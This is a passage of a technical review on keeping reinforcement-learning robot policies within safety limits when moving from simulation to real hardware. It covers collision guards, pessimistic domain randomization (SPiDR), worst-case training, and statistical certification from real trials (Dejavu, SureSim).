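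The researchers also tested whether an agent's own outputs predicted a collision in the next three steps, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Signals such as the agent's uncertainty about its next action scored between 0.30 and 0.67. The clearance ahead, calculated from depth images, scored between 0.76 and 0.83. The agents may still represent the danger somewhere in their networks, but the scores they give to possible actions don't reliably indicate it.

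Pham and colleagues therefore built a guard that ignores those scores and checks each forward step before the robot takes it. The guard blocks the step if the robot has already got stuck at the same position and heading, or if the depth image shows less than 5 cm of clearance at the end of the step. It then looks for the smallest turn that leads to a clear path, moves the robot one step that way and returns control to the agent. After blocking three steps in a row based on depth, it lets flagged steps through so that a false alarm cannot trap the robot.

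When collisions blocked movement, the guard removed 62% to 98% of the steps that ended in a collision and raised success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points across the five agents tested. When agents could slide along walls, the guard barely changed success rates but raised the share of runs that were both successful and collision-free by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

Most of the extra successes came from freeing robots that were already stuck. For the agent ETP-R1, the memory of past blockages alone raised success from 50.5% to 57.6%, about as much as the full guard did, but it did not increase collision-free successes. That increase came from the depth check. Even with the full guard, about a third of ETP-R1's successful runs included a collision. The guard left the agents' policies unchanged, so they learned nothing new about avoidance.

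Pham and colleagues have tested the guard only in simulation. They counted collisions without regard to speed, force or damage, and the buildings contained no moving people.

*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest real-world evidence. Two other instruction-following systems were tested on a wheeled robot, with 100 runs each across ten sites, and each run ended at the first collision. The system that used a single colour camera had succeeded in 61% of simulated runs but succeeded in only 22% of real ones, and it hit something in 51% of the real runs. The system that added a panoramic camera and a laser-scanned map succeeded in 51% of real runs and collided in 7%.

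The researchers note that simulators often hide collisions by letting robots slide along walls. The results do not show how much of the camera-only system's drop in performance was due to sliding, because the two systems had different sensors, maps and controllers, and real scenes also brought motion blur and unfamiliar surroundings. The laser-equipped system's collisions are easier to explain, since they all involved steps that were too low for the scanner to detect and that the robot's map had marked as open floor.

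## A race car and a quadruped that kept their safety limits only in simulation

A realistic penalty for simulated collisions is not enough if collisions are rarer in the simulator than in reality. As and colleagues showed this with a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They set a safety limit for each machine and trained policies in simulators with randomized physics. The policies stayed within the limits in simulation but far exceeded them on the real machines. The researchers' method, SPiDR ("Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization"), adds a penalty for actions whose outcomes vary across the simulators. Policies trained with it stayed within the limits both in simulation and on the real machines.

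### A hundred simulated floors

Domain randomization keeps the budget d of the constrained problem but averages the reward and cost of a policy π over many simulators:

maximise E[J(π, ξ)] subject to E[C(π, ξ)] ≤ d.

Here ξ is one setting of the simulated physics, such as a particular friction and motor strength. J(π, ξ) and C(π, ξ) are the policy's expected reward and cost in the simulator with that setting, and E is the average over the settings that training draws from.

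Suppose a walking robot trains on 100 simulated floors, and its safety limit allows it to fall in at most 10% of runs, averaged across the floors. With a fast gait, the robot never falls on 95 of the floors and always falls on the other 5, which are slippery. Its average is 5%, so the fast gait meets the limit. If the robot then works on a real floor that is slippery, it falls in every run, which is ten times the limit.

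The problem is averaging performance across floors, not gaps in the training set or errors in the simulated physics. The training set included the slippery floor, and the simulated robot fell on it just as the real one does. An average would be a reasonable measure for a robot that crosses a hundred different floors a day, but this robot will work on only one floor, and nobody knows in advance which kind it will be.

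A policy can also break the limit when all the simulators are identical, so that averaging over them has no effect. As and colleagues construct such a case, in which the simulators are slightly wrong. The robot chooses between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. If the simulators underestimate these probabilities by 10 percentage points, the riskier action leads there 60% of the time in simulation and 70% in reality, and the safer action 50% and 60%. If the budget allows 60%, training picks the riskier action, because it earns more reward and just meets the limit. In reality it breaks the limit, whereas the safer action would have met it. When riskier actions earn more reward, a policy that maximises reward will tend to use its whole budget, so even a small underestimate in the simulator can cause a violation in reality.

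### A bound on the real cost

As and colleagues prove that the real cost can exceed the average simulated cost only by an amount that depends on how wrong the simulators are:

C(π, real) ≤ E[C(π, ξ)] + (γL / (1 − γ)) · E[D(s, a, ξ)].

The left side is the policy's expected cost on the real machine. The first term on the right is its average simulated cost, which is all that plain randomization limits. The rest is the mismatch term, where s is the robot's state (its position, speed and so on), a is an action, and D(s, a, ξ) is the distance between the next state in simulator ξ and the next state in reality. If the next state is partly random, D is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. The average covers the simulator settings and the states and actions that the policy goes through in simulation. L is the most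 that expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. The discount factor γ makes each step count slightly less than the one before.

Small errors add up in this bound. With a typical γ of 0.99, γ / (1 − γ) equals 99. Suppose that moving the robot by a metre can change its expected future cost by at most 2, and that the simulators get its position wrong by 1 millimetre at every step. The mismatch term is then 99 × 2 × 0.001, or about 0.2, which is twice the budget in the floor example.

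For the fast gait, the real cost is 1 and the average simulated cost is 0.05, so the mismatch term must be at least 0.95. The mismatch comes from the 95 simulated floors with good grip, because those are the ones that differ from the real floor.

### Penalizing disagreement

Nobody can calculate D without data from the real machine. SPiDR therefore replaces it with something that a computer can measure in simulation. At each training step, the program takes the robot's current state and action and computes the next state in n simulators with different physics. It then measures how much the n predictions vary. This disagreement, v(s, a), is the variance of each component of the predicted state, added up over all the components. The learner trains on a penalized cost:

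penalized cost = c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a),

where c(s, a) is the ordinary cost of the step and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The budget and the rest of the training procedure stay the same.

In the floor example, a whole run counts as one step, with a cost of 0 if the robot stays up and 1 if it falls. The fast gait has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With λ = 1, its penalized cost is 0.0975, which barely meets the budget of 0.1. With λ = 2, it is 0.145, so training rejects the fast gait. A slow gait that never falls on any of the floors has zero cost and zero variance, so it meets the budget for any λ.

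In this example, a λ of 2 is enough to correctly reject the fast gait, but it doesn't guarantee a bound on the gait's real cost. The penalized cost would reach the real cost of 1 only at a λ of 20.

A group of eight simulators, with floors drawn at random from the hundred, includes no slippery floor about two times in three. But training uses many such groups in parallel, so the average penalty still reflects the slippery floors. On three simulated tasks, As and colleagues found that eight predictions per step were enough to keep policies within the limit, and that using up to 32 added little training time.

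They also mapped the disagreement for a simulated cart that balances a pole. It was highest with the pole near upright, where a small push can tip it either way, and it grew with the force applied to the cart. The penalty thus discourages a policy from relying on situations in which small errors have large effects. (Fusion researchers have used a related idea, training a controller to keep the plasma away from conditions that their simulator models badly.)

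This may explain why SPiDR also coped with some errors that its simulators did not vary. As and colleagues ran six tests that used a second simulator in place of the real world. In five, they changed something that had stayed fixed in training, such as the length of a walking robot's torso. In the sixth, they trained a car on a simple model without tyre forces, then tested it in a simulator that included them. SPiDR met the safety limit in all six tests, while plain randomization met it in none. A robot that is moving fast and close to falling is sensitive to almost any change, so disagreement between simulators with different motor strengths is probably also high in many of the states where a longer torso would cause trouble.

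### The tests on hardware

The race car had to reach a target without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. The penalty for hitting an obstacle was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so a crash at twice the speed carried four times the penalty. This is more realistic than the collision penalties common in indoor navigation, which are the same for light and severe crashes.

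The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at every time step in which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range. Excessive joint movement can make the robot's legs hit each other, which may cause a fall or damage the hardware.

As and colleagues tested each policy in five trials on the car or ten on the Go1. On both machines, plain domain randomization stayed within the safety limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it in both. They repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO, a different and widely used RL algorithm, and got the same result.

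On the car, SPiDR's caution also earned it more reward. It drove more slowly and did not overshoot the target, whereas the policy from plain randomization often did. On the Go1, the two methods earned similar rewards, which fell by about the same amount from simulation to reality.

That similarity makes the violation easy to miss. An engineer who watched the Go1 walk, or recorded only its reward, would have concluded that plain randomization had transferred well. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey on robot manipulation, warns that a policy can succeed at its task in the real world and still depend on a safety assumption that no longer holds there.

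The researchers also tried two simpler remedies with the car. The first was to train with a lower budget than the real one. Budgets of 7.5 and 0 both reduced the real cost, but even a budget of 0 didn't produce a policy that met the limit. A lower budget also applies the same penalty in every situation, so it makes the car as cautious where the simulators agree as where they don't.

The second remedy, which they tested only in simulation, was to randomize more widely. They widened the range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the car still broke the limit when it drove in the simulator that models tyre forces, probably because no throttle setting can make the simple model skid.

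The hardware results are good evidence that SPiDR can keep a measurable cost within its limit, but weaker evidence that it can prevent catastrophes. For the Go1, As and colleagues set the limit on joint angles because the robot can measure them reliably. A policy can enter the outer quarter of a joint's range many times in a single run, so ten trials are enough to reveal a large difference in how often this happens, but too few to reveal a difference in a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs.

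### What the guarantee assumes

SPiDR includes a theorem that any policy that meets the penalized limit in simulation will also meet the real limit, provided the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch term. The theorem follows almost directly from the bound, but it is hard to know whether the penalty is large enough.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest mismatch among the simulators is at most

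A·v(s, a) + B·ε + √(F/n) + G/n,

where A, B, F and G are constants, apart from a slowly growing dependence on n, and ε limits how far reality and the individual simulators may lie from the average simulator. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms. It does nothing for B·ε, which is the error that remains however many versions of the simulator the program compares.

The proof measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if reality can produce an outcome that is impossible in the simulators. The theorem therefore does not cover a hazard that every simulator omits. If all 100 simulated floors had good grip, the robot would never fall on them with the fast gait, the predictions would all agree, and the penalty would be λ × 0 = 0, however large λ was. The robot would still fall every time on the real slippery floor.

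The theorem also requires some minimum spread among the predictions, or the variance would underestimate any mismatch. As and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since many real systems are noisy. But noise of the same size everywhere would satisfy the assumption without helping the learner locate a missing hazard. The guarantee therefore holds only relative to the set of simulators the designers assumed, which is one reason to look for guarantees based on real trials.

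In their six simulated tests, As and colleagues had both the training simulators and the stand-in for reality, so they could compare the penalty with the gap between training cost and test cost. The penalty was larger in all six, although only just for a walking humanoid. On hardware, they could compare only the final costs. They describe disagreement as "a good heuristic" in their summary of the method, and that seems fair.

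Studies of world models, which are simulators learned from data, also suggest that disagreement between models can be an unreliable measure of error. *Position* (2025) shows on a small synthetic dataset that disagreement can stay low where all the models share the same systematic error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tests the uncertainty estimates of a learned robot simulator. At 100 steps ahead, a range that should have contained the true value 68% of the time contained it only 15% of the time, even with independently trained models. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement ranked prediction errors fairly well in situations typical of a trained policy (correlation 0.68), but hardly at all in situations produced by random behaviour (0.03). These figures do not carry over directly to SPiDR, which compares physics simulators with different settings rather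 than learned models. But its simulators all use the same equations, so they share any error in those equations.

λ is also hard to choose, because the value that the theorem requires depends on D and L, which engineers can estimate only with real data. In practice, As and colleagues chose a range of values that made the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then started with the largest value on the real machine and lowered it until the real cost came close to the budget. On the car, they settled on 45 after trying values up to 65. The first deployment is safe only if the initial λ is large enough, and engineers cannot confirm this in simulation.

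A large penalty can also make a policy too cautious. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) criticizes SPiDR for randomizing very little during training, and argues that wider ranges can make its penalty so conservative that it hinders learning. Designers must choose between narrow ranges, which may leave out the real machine, and wide ones, which make the simulators' predictions differ on nearly everything. Letting the robot keep learning after deployment can recover some of the lost performance. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses SPiDR to train a cautious starting policy and then improves it through further practice. In simulated tests, the policy earned nearly the best possible reward without exceeding the safety limit while it learned.

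### Training for the worst case

A stricter approach requires the policy to meet the limit in every simulator, instead of on average. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) sets the problem out in this way, judging both reward and cost in the worst case:

maximise min J(π, ξ) subject to max C(π, ξ) ≤ d,

where the minimum and maximum are over all the settings ξ.

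The fast gait has a worst-case cost of 1, so it fails the limit, with no λ to tune. But if someone added a floor of wet ice on which the robot falls with any gait, the robot could meet the limit only by standing still. The average cost would barely change, because the ice is one floor in 101.

The simulator that is worst for reward may also differ from the one that is worst for cost. For example, thick carpet might slow the robot most, while ice makes it fall. This difference makes the problem inherently hard to solve, according to As and colleagues.

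Very wide ranges can also cause problems in ordinary randomization. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that they can introduce unsolvable scenarios and degrade performance. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes the resulting policies as robust but inefficient on real robots.

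Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, collect data in a single simulator instead of searching through simulators for the worst one. For each recorded step, their method computes an altered next state by changing the robot's movement by about 2% on average, in whatever way raises expected future cost the most. The learner then updates its cost estimates as if the altered state had occurred. The method does the same for reward, using a second set of alterations chosen to lower it the most.

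*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) presents a milder method, RAMU. For each step, RAMU generates five randomly altered next states, changing the movement by up to 20% in either direction, and ranks them by expected future cost. It gives the worst state a weight of 46% and the best 6%, whereas a plain average would give each 20%. Applied to the hundred floors, the same weighting would raise the fast gait's cost from 0.05 to about 0.19, enough to reject it without treating every floor as slippery.

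Queeney and colleagues compared these methods on five simulated tasks with carts, walkers and four-legged robots. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the budget allowed 100 unsafe ones. They also included adversarial training, in which a second learner sometimes takes over the robot's actions and tries to maximize cost. They then tested every policy in simulators with altered physics. The table shows average reward and cost relative to constrained RL in a single simulator.

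| Training method | Within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained RL in one simulator | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomization of the wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Randomization of the right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary acting 5% of the time | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Worst-case 2% alterations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary acting 10% of the time | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

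Randomizing the parameter that later changed had an advantage, because training then included half of the test conditions. The resulting policies still broke the safety limit in 24% of cases, which Queeney and colleagues attribute to the method's focus on average performance. Randomizing a different parameter was hardly better than not randomizing at all.

Caution sometimes lowered reward. Randomization earned the most, and only the more aggressive adversary earned less than the baseline. The other cautious methods beat the baseline on average because the baseline's policies did badly once the physics changed. Training with worst-case alterations lowered the reward that policies earned in the original simulator on most tasks.

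RAMU did far worse on real hardware. When As and colleagues ran it on the Go1, the robot followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. With SPiDR, it completed every trial without falling. RAMU had trained in a single simulator with default settings, so this is not a fair comparison of the two attitudes to risk. As and colleagues suspect that the lack of randomized physics was the main reason for the falls, and note that engineers could combine RAMU with randomization. Still, the result suggests that stretching or shrinking recorded movements by a few percent is a poor substitute for training under different physical conditions, at least for a legged robot.

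All of these methods limit the total or average cost over a run. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead limits the highest cost at any single moment, which better suits a failure that must not happen even once. In its test on a simulated running robot, training under strongly perturbed physics lowered the reward during training. Under a milder perturbation afterwards, the policy stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the alternatives. The method has not been tested on a real machine, where the perturbation may be of a kind that training did not include.

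### Larger penalties and unstable training

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, November 2026) addresses a different part of the problem, which is how to keep a policy within its limit while it learns in simulation. The paper reports tests on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie, a very small drone.

RSGF-RL checks each update to the policy before applying it. PPO first computes a change that should increase reward, and RSGF-RL estimates from simulated runs how that change would affect the safety constraint. It applies the change if it passes a test designed to keep the policy within the limit, and otherwise substitutes the closest change that passes. This resembles the safety filters that check a drone's commands in flight, but RSGF-RL filters policy updates during training, and the deployed robot runs without the filter.

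For walking, the humanoid had to keep its pelvis at least 67 cm above the ground, stay within set angles of lean, and keep its centre of pressure inside the area supported by its feet. In simulation, it violated these conditions much less often with RSGF-RL than with ordinary PPO, and eventually earned a comparable reward. Mestres and colleagues also trained it to squat and crawl within height limits. On the squatting task, ordinary PPO with a correctly weighted safety penalty achieved about the same safety and reward as RSGF-RL. But the right weight varied greatly between tasks, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

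The drone had to hover at a series of targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved toward it. Ordinary PPO traded safety for a higher task reward, even with penalties for entering an obstacle's safety margin, being about to enter it, and colliding. When the researchers increased the penalties, training became unstable.

This result matters to anyone hoping to prevent catastrophes by penalizing them more heavily. Mestres and colleagues don't explain the instability, but say more careful tuning might have helped. One likely cause is noise. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points and collisions occur in about one run in a hundred, a batch of 100 runs may contain none, one or several, and each collision lowers the batch's average reward by 10 points. The learner's updates may then mostly reflect chance.

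RSGF-RL has no penalty weight, and the researchers report that its own settings needed little tuning for the drone. But one of them was 5,000 times larger for the drone than for the humanoid, so users still have to adapt training to the task.

The safety guarantee applies to the training environment, where it limits, with high probability, how far a policy can exceed the constraint during training, given enough simulated runs and sufficiently accurate estimates. For transfer to the real robots, Mestres and colleagues relied on ordinary randomization of quantities such as friction, sensor error and command delay, so the constraint is still an average over simulators. They aimed to keep the humanoid's chance of a violation below 10% per run, and a gait that falls on 5 floors out of 100 would meet that target.

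The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet some of its assumptions, including the required number of runs. Discounting weakens it further. Each step counts 1% less than the one before, so a violation at the end of a 500-step run counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. With those settings and a 10% target, their formula gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability of a violation, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The simulated policies were much safer than this bound implies.

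Both robots ran the policies without further training. The real drone stayed inside its arena and avoided two obstacles that approached it. Mestres and colleagues give no counts of real trials or violations, so their hardware tests show that the policies can work on real robots but not how often they fail.

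## Using real trials to certify a policy trained in simulation

The most direct way to learn how often a robot fails in reality is to run it many times and count the failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this first drops below 5% at n = 299. A tester who sees no failures in 299 real trials can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

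For rarer failures, roughly 3/p trials are needed. The table shows how long they would take at six minutes per trial, the pace at which Kadian and colleagues ran their indoor robot.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at six minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 3.4 years |

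(For the same reason, driverless cars have to cover enormous distances before anyone can judge their record on road deaths.)

A tester who wants to allow for one failure needs 473 trials instead of 299, and must decide this in advance. Someone who plans 299 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 would pass a policy with a true failure rate of 1% about 7.6% of the time, not 5%. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials and so not passing the original test.

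The tester also has to detect each failure. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, reports that the best of thirteen automatic detectors scored only 0.77 at judging whether a robot arm had completed its task. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a detector misses one failure in five, the tester needs 373 apparently clean trials instead of 299.

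### When simulated trials can replace real ones

SureSim, a method that Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) present in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, uses simulated trials to reduce the number of real ones. The tester runs the policy on n setups both in reality and in simulation, and on many more in simulation only. The estimate of real performance is

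average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the n pairs.

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. More simulation makes the first term more precise, but the correction becomes more precise only with more real trials. The method therefore helps only if the paired differences vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores have equal variance, this requires their correlation to exceed 0.5.

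Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For a policy trained only on a tomato, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72 across objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than testing without simulation would have needed for the same precision. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

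They also tried up to 50,000 simulated trials for the second policy, but the interval stopped narrowing after about 5,000. Robotics researchers rarely measure whether a policy that passes in simulation also passes in reality, according to the survey by Li and colleagues, so they often cannot know in advance whether simulation will reduce the number of real trials they need.

SureSim estimates average performance, and it probably wouldn't reduce the number of real trials needed to test for a rare catastrophe. A million simulated runs without a failure provide no evidence about hazards that the simulator omits. To show that such hazards cause failures in fewer than 1% of real runs, the tester needs 299 clean real trials, the same number as without a simulator. Simulation could reduce that number if the tester knew that it reproduced, say, nine out of ten real failures, but the tester would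 need a collection of real failures to establish that.

### The risk of the test itself

Real trials may cause the failure they are meant to rule out. Tangri and Calliess object that deployment decisions now rest on either unquantified judgment or trials of "the very policy whose safety is in doubt".

Skipping the trials doesn't remove the risk, because the first 299 runs in service would be at least as dangerous as 299 trials and would probably have fewer precautions. Testing can also stop at the first failure. A policy that fails in 5% of runs would fail about 15 times in 299 trials, but a tester who stops at the first failure would see only one, on average at the 20th trial. Testers can also make failures less harmful, for example by using a very light drone or by leaving a robot's built-in collision avoidance on.

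These replies are convincing for a robot that bumps into furniture, but less so for a machine whose first failure could kill someone. A test in which failures do less harm may also no longer resemble deployment.

### Scoring a new policy on the old policy's runs

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, tests a new policy without running it. It requires a policy that already runs safely on the real system, such as the current controller. Both policies must choose their actions partly at random, so that the current policy sometimes takes actions that the new one would take more often.

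Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal by a wide corridor, where it never collides, or by a narrow passage, where it collides 30% of the time. The current policy takes the passage in 10% of runs, and the new one would take it in 20%. In 1,000 real runs, the current policy takes the passage about 100 times and collides about 30 times. The new policy is twice as likely to take the passage, so each collision counts double. This gives an estimate of about 60 collisions per 1,000 runs, or 6%, which matches the new policy's true rate (30% of 20%).

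Over many steps, the weights multiply. The cost at step t is multiplied by

ρₜ = ∏ π̃(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π(aᵢ | sᵢ), for all steps i up to t,

where π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the current policy takes action aᵢ in state sᵢ, and π̃(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the same probability for the new policy. A computer can calculate both exactly, and the costs come from the real system. The simulator plays no part in the calculation, which is why its quality does not affect the guarantee. By contrast, SPiDR's guarantee for untested policies depends on the set of simulators that its designers chose.

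The full procedure repeats four steps:

1. Train a candidate policy in simulation, starting from the current policy and penalizing large departures from it. Then freeze the candidate.
2. Score the stored real runs of the current policy as if the candidate had produced them.
3. If the evidence is not yet strong enough, collect another 32 or 64 runs with the current policy and check again.
4. If the candidate passes, deploy it and start a new collection of runs. If it uses up its data allowance, or looks unlikely to pass within it, reject it and keep the runs for the next candidate.

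The designers must not use the current policy's stored runs to train or choose the candidate, because that would bias the test in the candidate's favour.

To decide when the evidence is strong enough, Dejavu uses an imaginary gambler who bets that the candidate's expected cost is below the limit. The gambler starts with a capital of 1, and each run changes it to

Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ · (1 + λₙ(m − Yₙ)),

where m is the limit and Yₙ the weighted cost of run n, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λₙ is the size of the bet, fixed before the run. If the true cost is at or above the limit, the gambler cannot expect a profit, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, Dejavu can accept the candidate with at most a 5% risk of error.

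In the simplest case, this gives the same answer as counting trials. Suppose a tester uses the gambler to judge a policy from its own runs. The crash probability limit is 1%, and no run crashes. With the largest bet, the capital grows by a factor of 1/0.99 per run and reaches 20 after 299 runs, but a single crash would reduce it to zero. Dejavu halves the maximum bet, so a crash removes at most half the capital, and the test takes 595 clean runs. In return, the tester can check after every run and continue after a crash without raising the risk of error.

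Using another policy's runs takes more runs. Tangri and Calliess cap the weights at about 2.7, so one crash can count as much as 2.7, and the gambler has to bet more cautiously. Certifying the same limit would then take about 1,600 clean runs, but the current policy may produce these during its normal work, without added risk.

### What "probably safe" means

Tangri and Calliess call a policy safe if its expected cost is within the limit, so a safe policy can still crash. If each crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a safe policy may crash in up to 1% of runs.

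"Probably" applies to the whole series of deployed policies, however long it becomes. In their tests, Tangri and Calliess allowed a 10% chance that any policy in the series would exceed the limit, with 2.5% for the starting policy and 7.5% for all later updates. If each update had its own 5% risk of error, the risks would add up to 100% after 20 tests, and there would be no guarantee. Dejavu instead divides the 7.5% into shrinking portions (a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on) that never add up to more than 7.5%.

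When a test accepts a candidate, later tests can reuse its share of the total risk, because a correct acceptance uses none of it and a wrong one means the guarantee has already failed. In a long run of acceptances, the risk available to each test settles at about 65% of the total instead of shrinking to zero.

The starting policy must either be safe by design or pass a test based on its own real runs, so the objection to testing a doubtful policy still applies to it. Designers can reduce the danger by making this policy very cautious. For two of their three tasks, Tangri and Calliess trained it in simulation with a cost limit of 0.5 instead of 5, or 1 instead of 8, and then checked it over 256 runs. They chose these limits by trying the resulting policies under the worst conditions the target system could present. Designers of a real system may not know those conditions.

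### Tests with optimistic simulators

Tangri and Calliess have tested Dejavu only in simulation, with a second simulator in place of the real system. They deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. In one task, an agent crosses a small frozen lake and is penalized for each icy tile it enters. Its moves succeeded 50% of the time in training but only 30% to 40% of the time in the second simulator. In another task, a running robot has to stay below a speed limit, and its motors were 10% to 30% stronger in the second simulator than in training. In the third, a navigation task with hazard zones, the second simulator also delayed each command by one step.

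Dejavu stayed within its allowed risk on all three tasks, over 20 training runs per task. It also earned more reward than either SPiDR or an older statistical test. Both of those were safe too, but the older test rarely approved an improvement. A method that learned directly on the target system earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. Twenty runs are too few to measure a 10% risk precisely, but they would probably have revealed a guarantee that was badly wrong.

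On the running task, Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million steps from the target system, or about 9,600 runs. SPiDR officially used none, but that count leaves out the trial deployments Tangri and Calliess used to tune its penalty for each task.

The guarantee also assumes that the weights never exceed the cap, but in the tests they did. On the running task, the cap removed about a fifth of the total weight on average, which makes a candidate's cost appear lower than it is. If a fifth were missing at every step, the estimate could be too low by as much as 20, against a limit of 5. The actual error was probably much smaller, because the missing weight builds up late in a run, when discounting makes costs count less. Separate checks found that the deployed policies were safe as often as promised, though the formal guarantee did not strictly cover them.

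A bad simulator makes Dejavu slower. The number of runs it needs depends on the slack, the gap between a candidate's real cost and the limit. When most of the uncertainty comes from variation between runs, halving the slack roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. With a limit of 10, for example, a candidate with a real cost of 9 would need about four times as many runs as one with a real cost of 8. Optimistic simulators tend to produce candidates with little or no slack, because training pushes the simulated cost up to the limit.

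Dejavu also assumes that the real system does not change, so it does not yet account for motors wearing out or floors getting wet.

### A backup policy for unfamiliar buildings

Dejavu certifies a policy for the system that supplied the data, but a mobile robot may have to work in buildings it has never entered. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) trains two policies for this purpose. A performance policy steers the robot toward its goal, and a backup policy avoids collisions. A separate network, the safety critic, estimates how much danger the robot is in, and the backup policy overrides the performance policy when that estimate passes a threshold.

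The critic learns from how close the robot comes to failure, so it can learn even from near misses. Hsu and colleagues report that this significantly reduced safety violations compared with critics that learned only from whether a violation had occurred.

Sim-to-Lab-to-Real adds a stage called Lab between the first simulator and reality. Lab is more realistic than the first simulator, and safety matters more there, so the override is active while the robot explores. The paper then uses a statistical framework called PAC-Bayes to calculate a bound on average results across new environments. The bound holds with high probability, provided that the new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. The lower bounds on performance and safety were between 70% and 90%, so even the best allows a failure in one out of ten new environments.

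In the real trials, a four-legged robot navigated ten indoor spaces, three times each, using a colour camera without depth information. Hsu and colleagues describe the results as strong generalization. But even if all 30 runs were independent and free of failures, they would only rule out a failure rate above 9.5%.

The override also partly addresses the objection about risky trials, since testers can try a doubtful policy with the backup ready to take over. However, the backup policy and the critic come from the same training as the policy they protect, so a hazard missing from that training could cause all three to fail.

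### Measuring the simulator's error

Engineers can also measure a model's error directly and design the controller to tolerate it. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) do this in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*. They compare a simple model of a TurtleBot, which uses three equations to predict its position and heading, to a detailed simulator that includes random variation.

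The method samples starting states across the whole range and applies each possible command for a hundredth of a second, repeating this 1,000 times in the detailed simulator. It then fits a function γ(x, u) that bounds the difference between the simple model's prediction and the simulator's average result for any state x and command u. The function includes a margin for states between the samples and another for the limited number of repeats. The last step is to design a controller for the simple model that reaches the target and avoids obstacles even if every prediction is off by as much as γ allows.

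An earlier controller, whose error function ignored random variation, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting position. The new one had no collisions in 1,000 runs. Sangeerth and colleagues guarantee with 95.95% confidence that the average path avoids the obstacles. This guarantee is weak for a single run, because a robot that swerved into the left wall in half its runs and the right wall in the other half would still have an average path safely down the middle.

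The experiments also used the detailed simulator in place of a real TurtleBot, so the results do not show that the controller is safe on the real robot. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to use real measurements in future work. That would be much slower, because someone would have to return the robot to the same position and heading before each repeat.

### Policies that keep learning after deployment

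A certificate based on trials covers only the tested policy, but some robots keep adapting after deployment. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* proposes a policy that estimates the properties of its real environment from experience. The policy acts cautiously while its estimate is poor and takes more risk as the estimate improves.

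*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* tested adaptation on a real industrial arm. The policy from simulation still ran into the arm's joint limits when reaching for some targets. Further training for reward alone made this worse, because the arm learned to speed up and overshoot. The researchers then trained the policy with a safety limit ten times stricter than the one used in simulation. The arm moved more slowly near the targets, or stayed away from them, and hit its limits less often. On a separate grasping task, safe adaptation raised the real success rate from 20% to 60% and eliminated safety violations, averaged over only five training runs.

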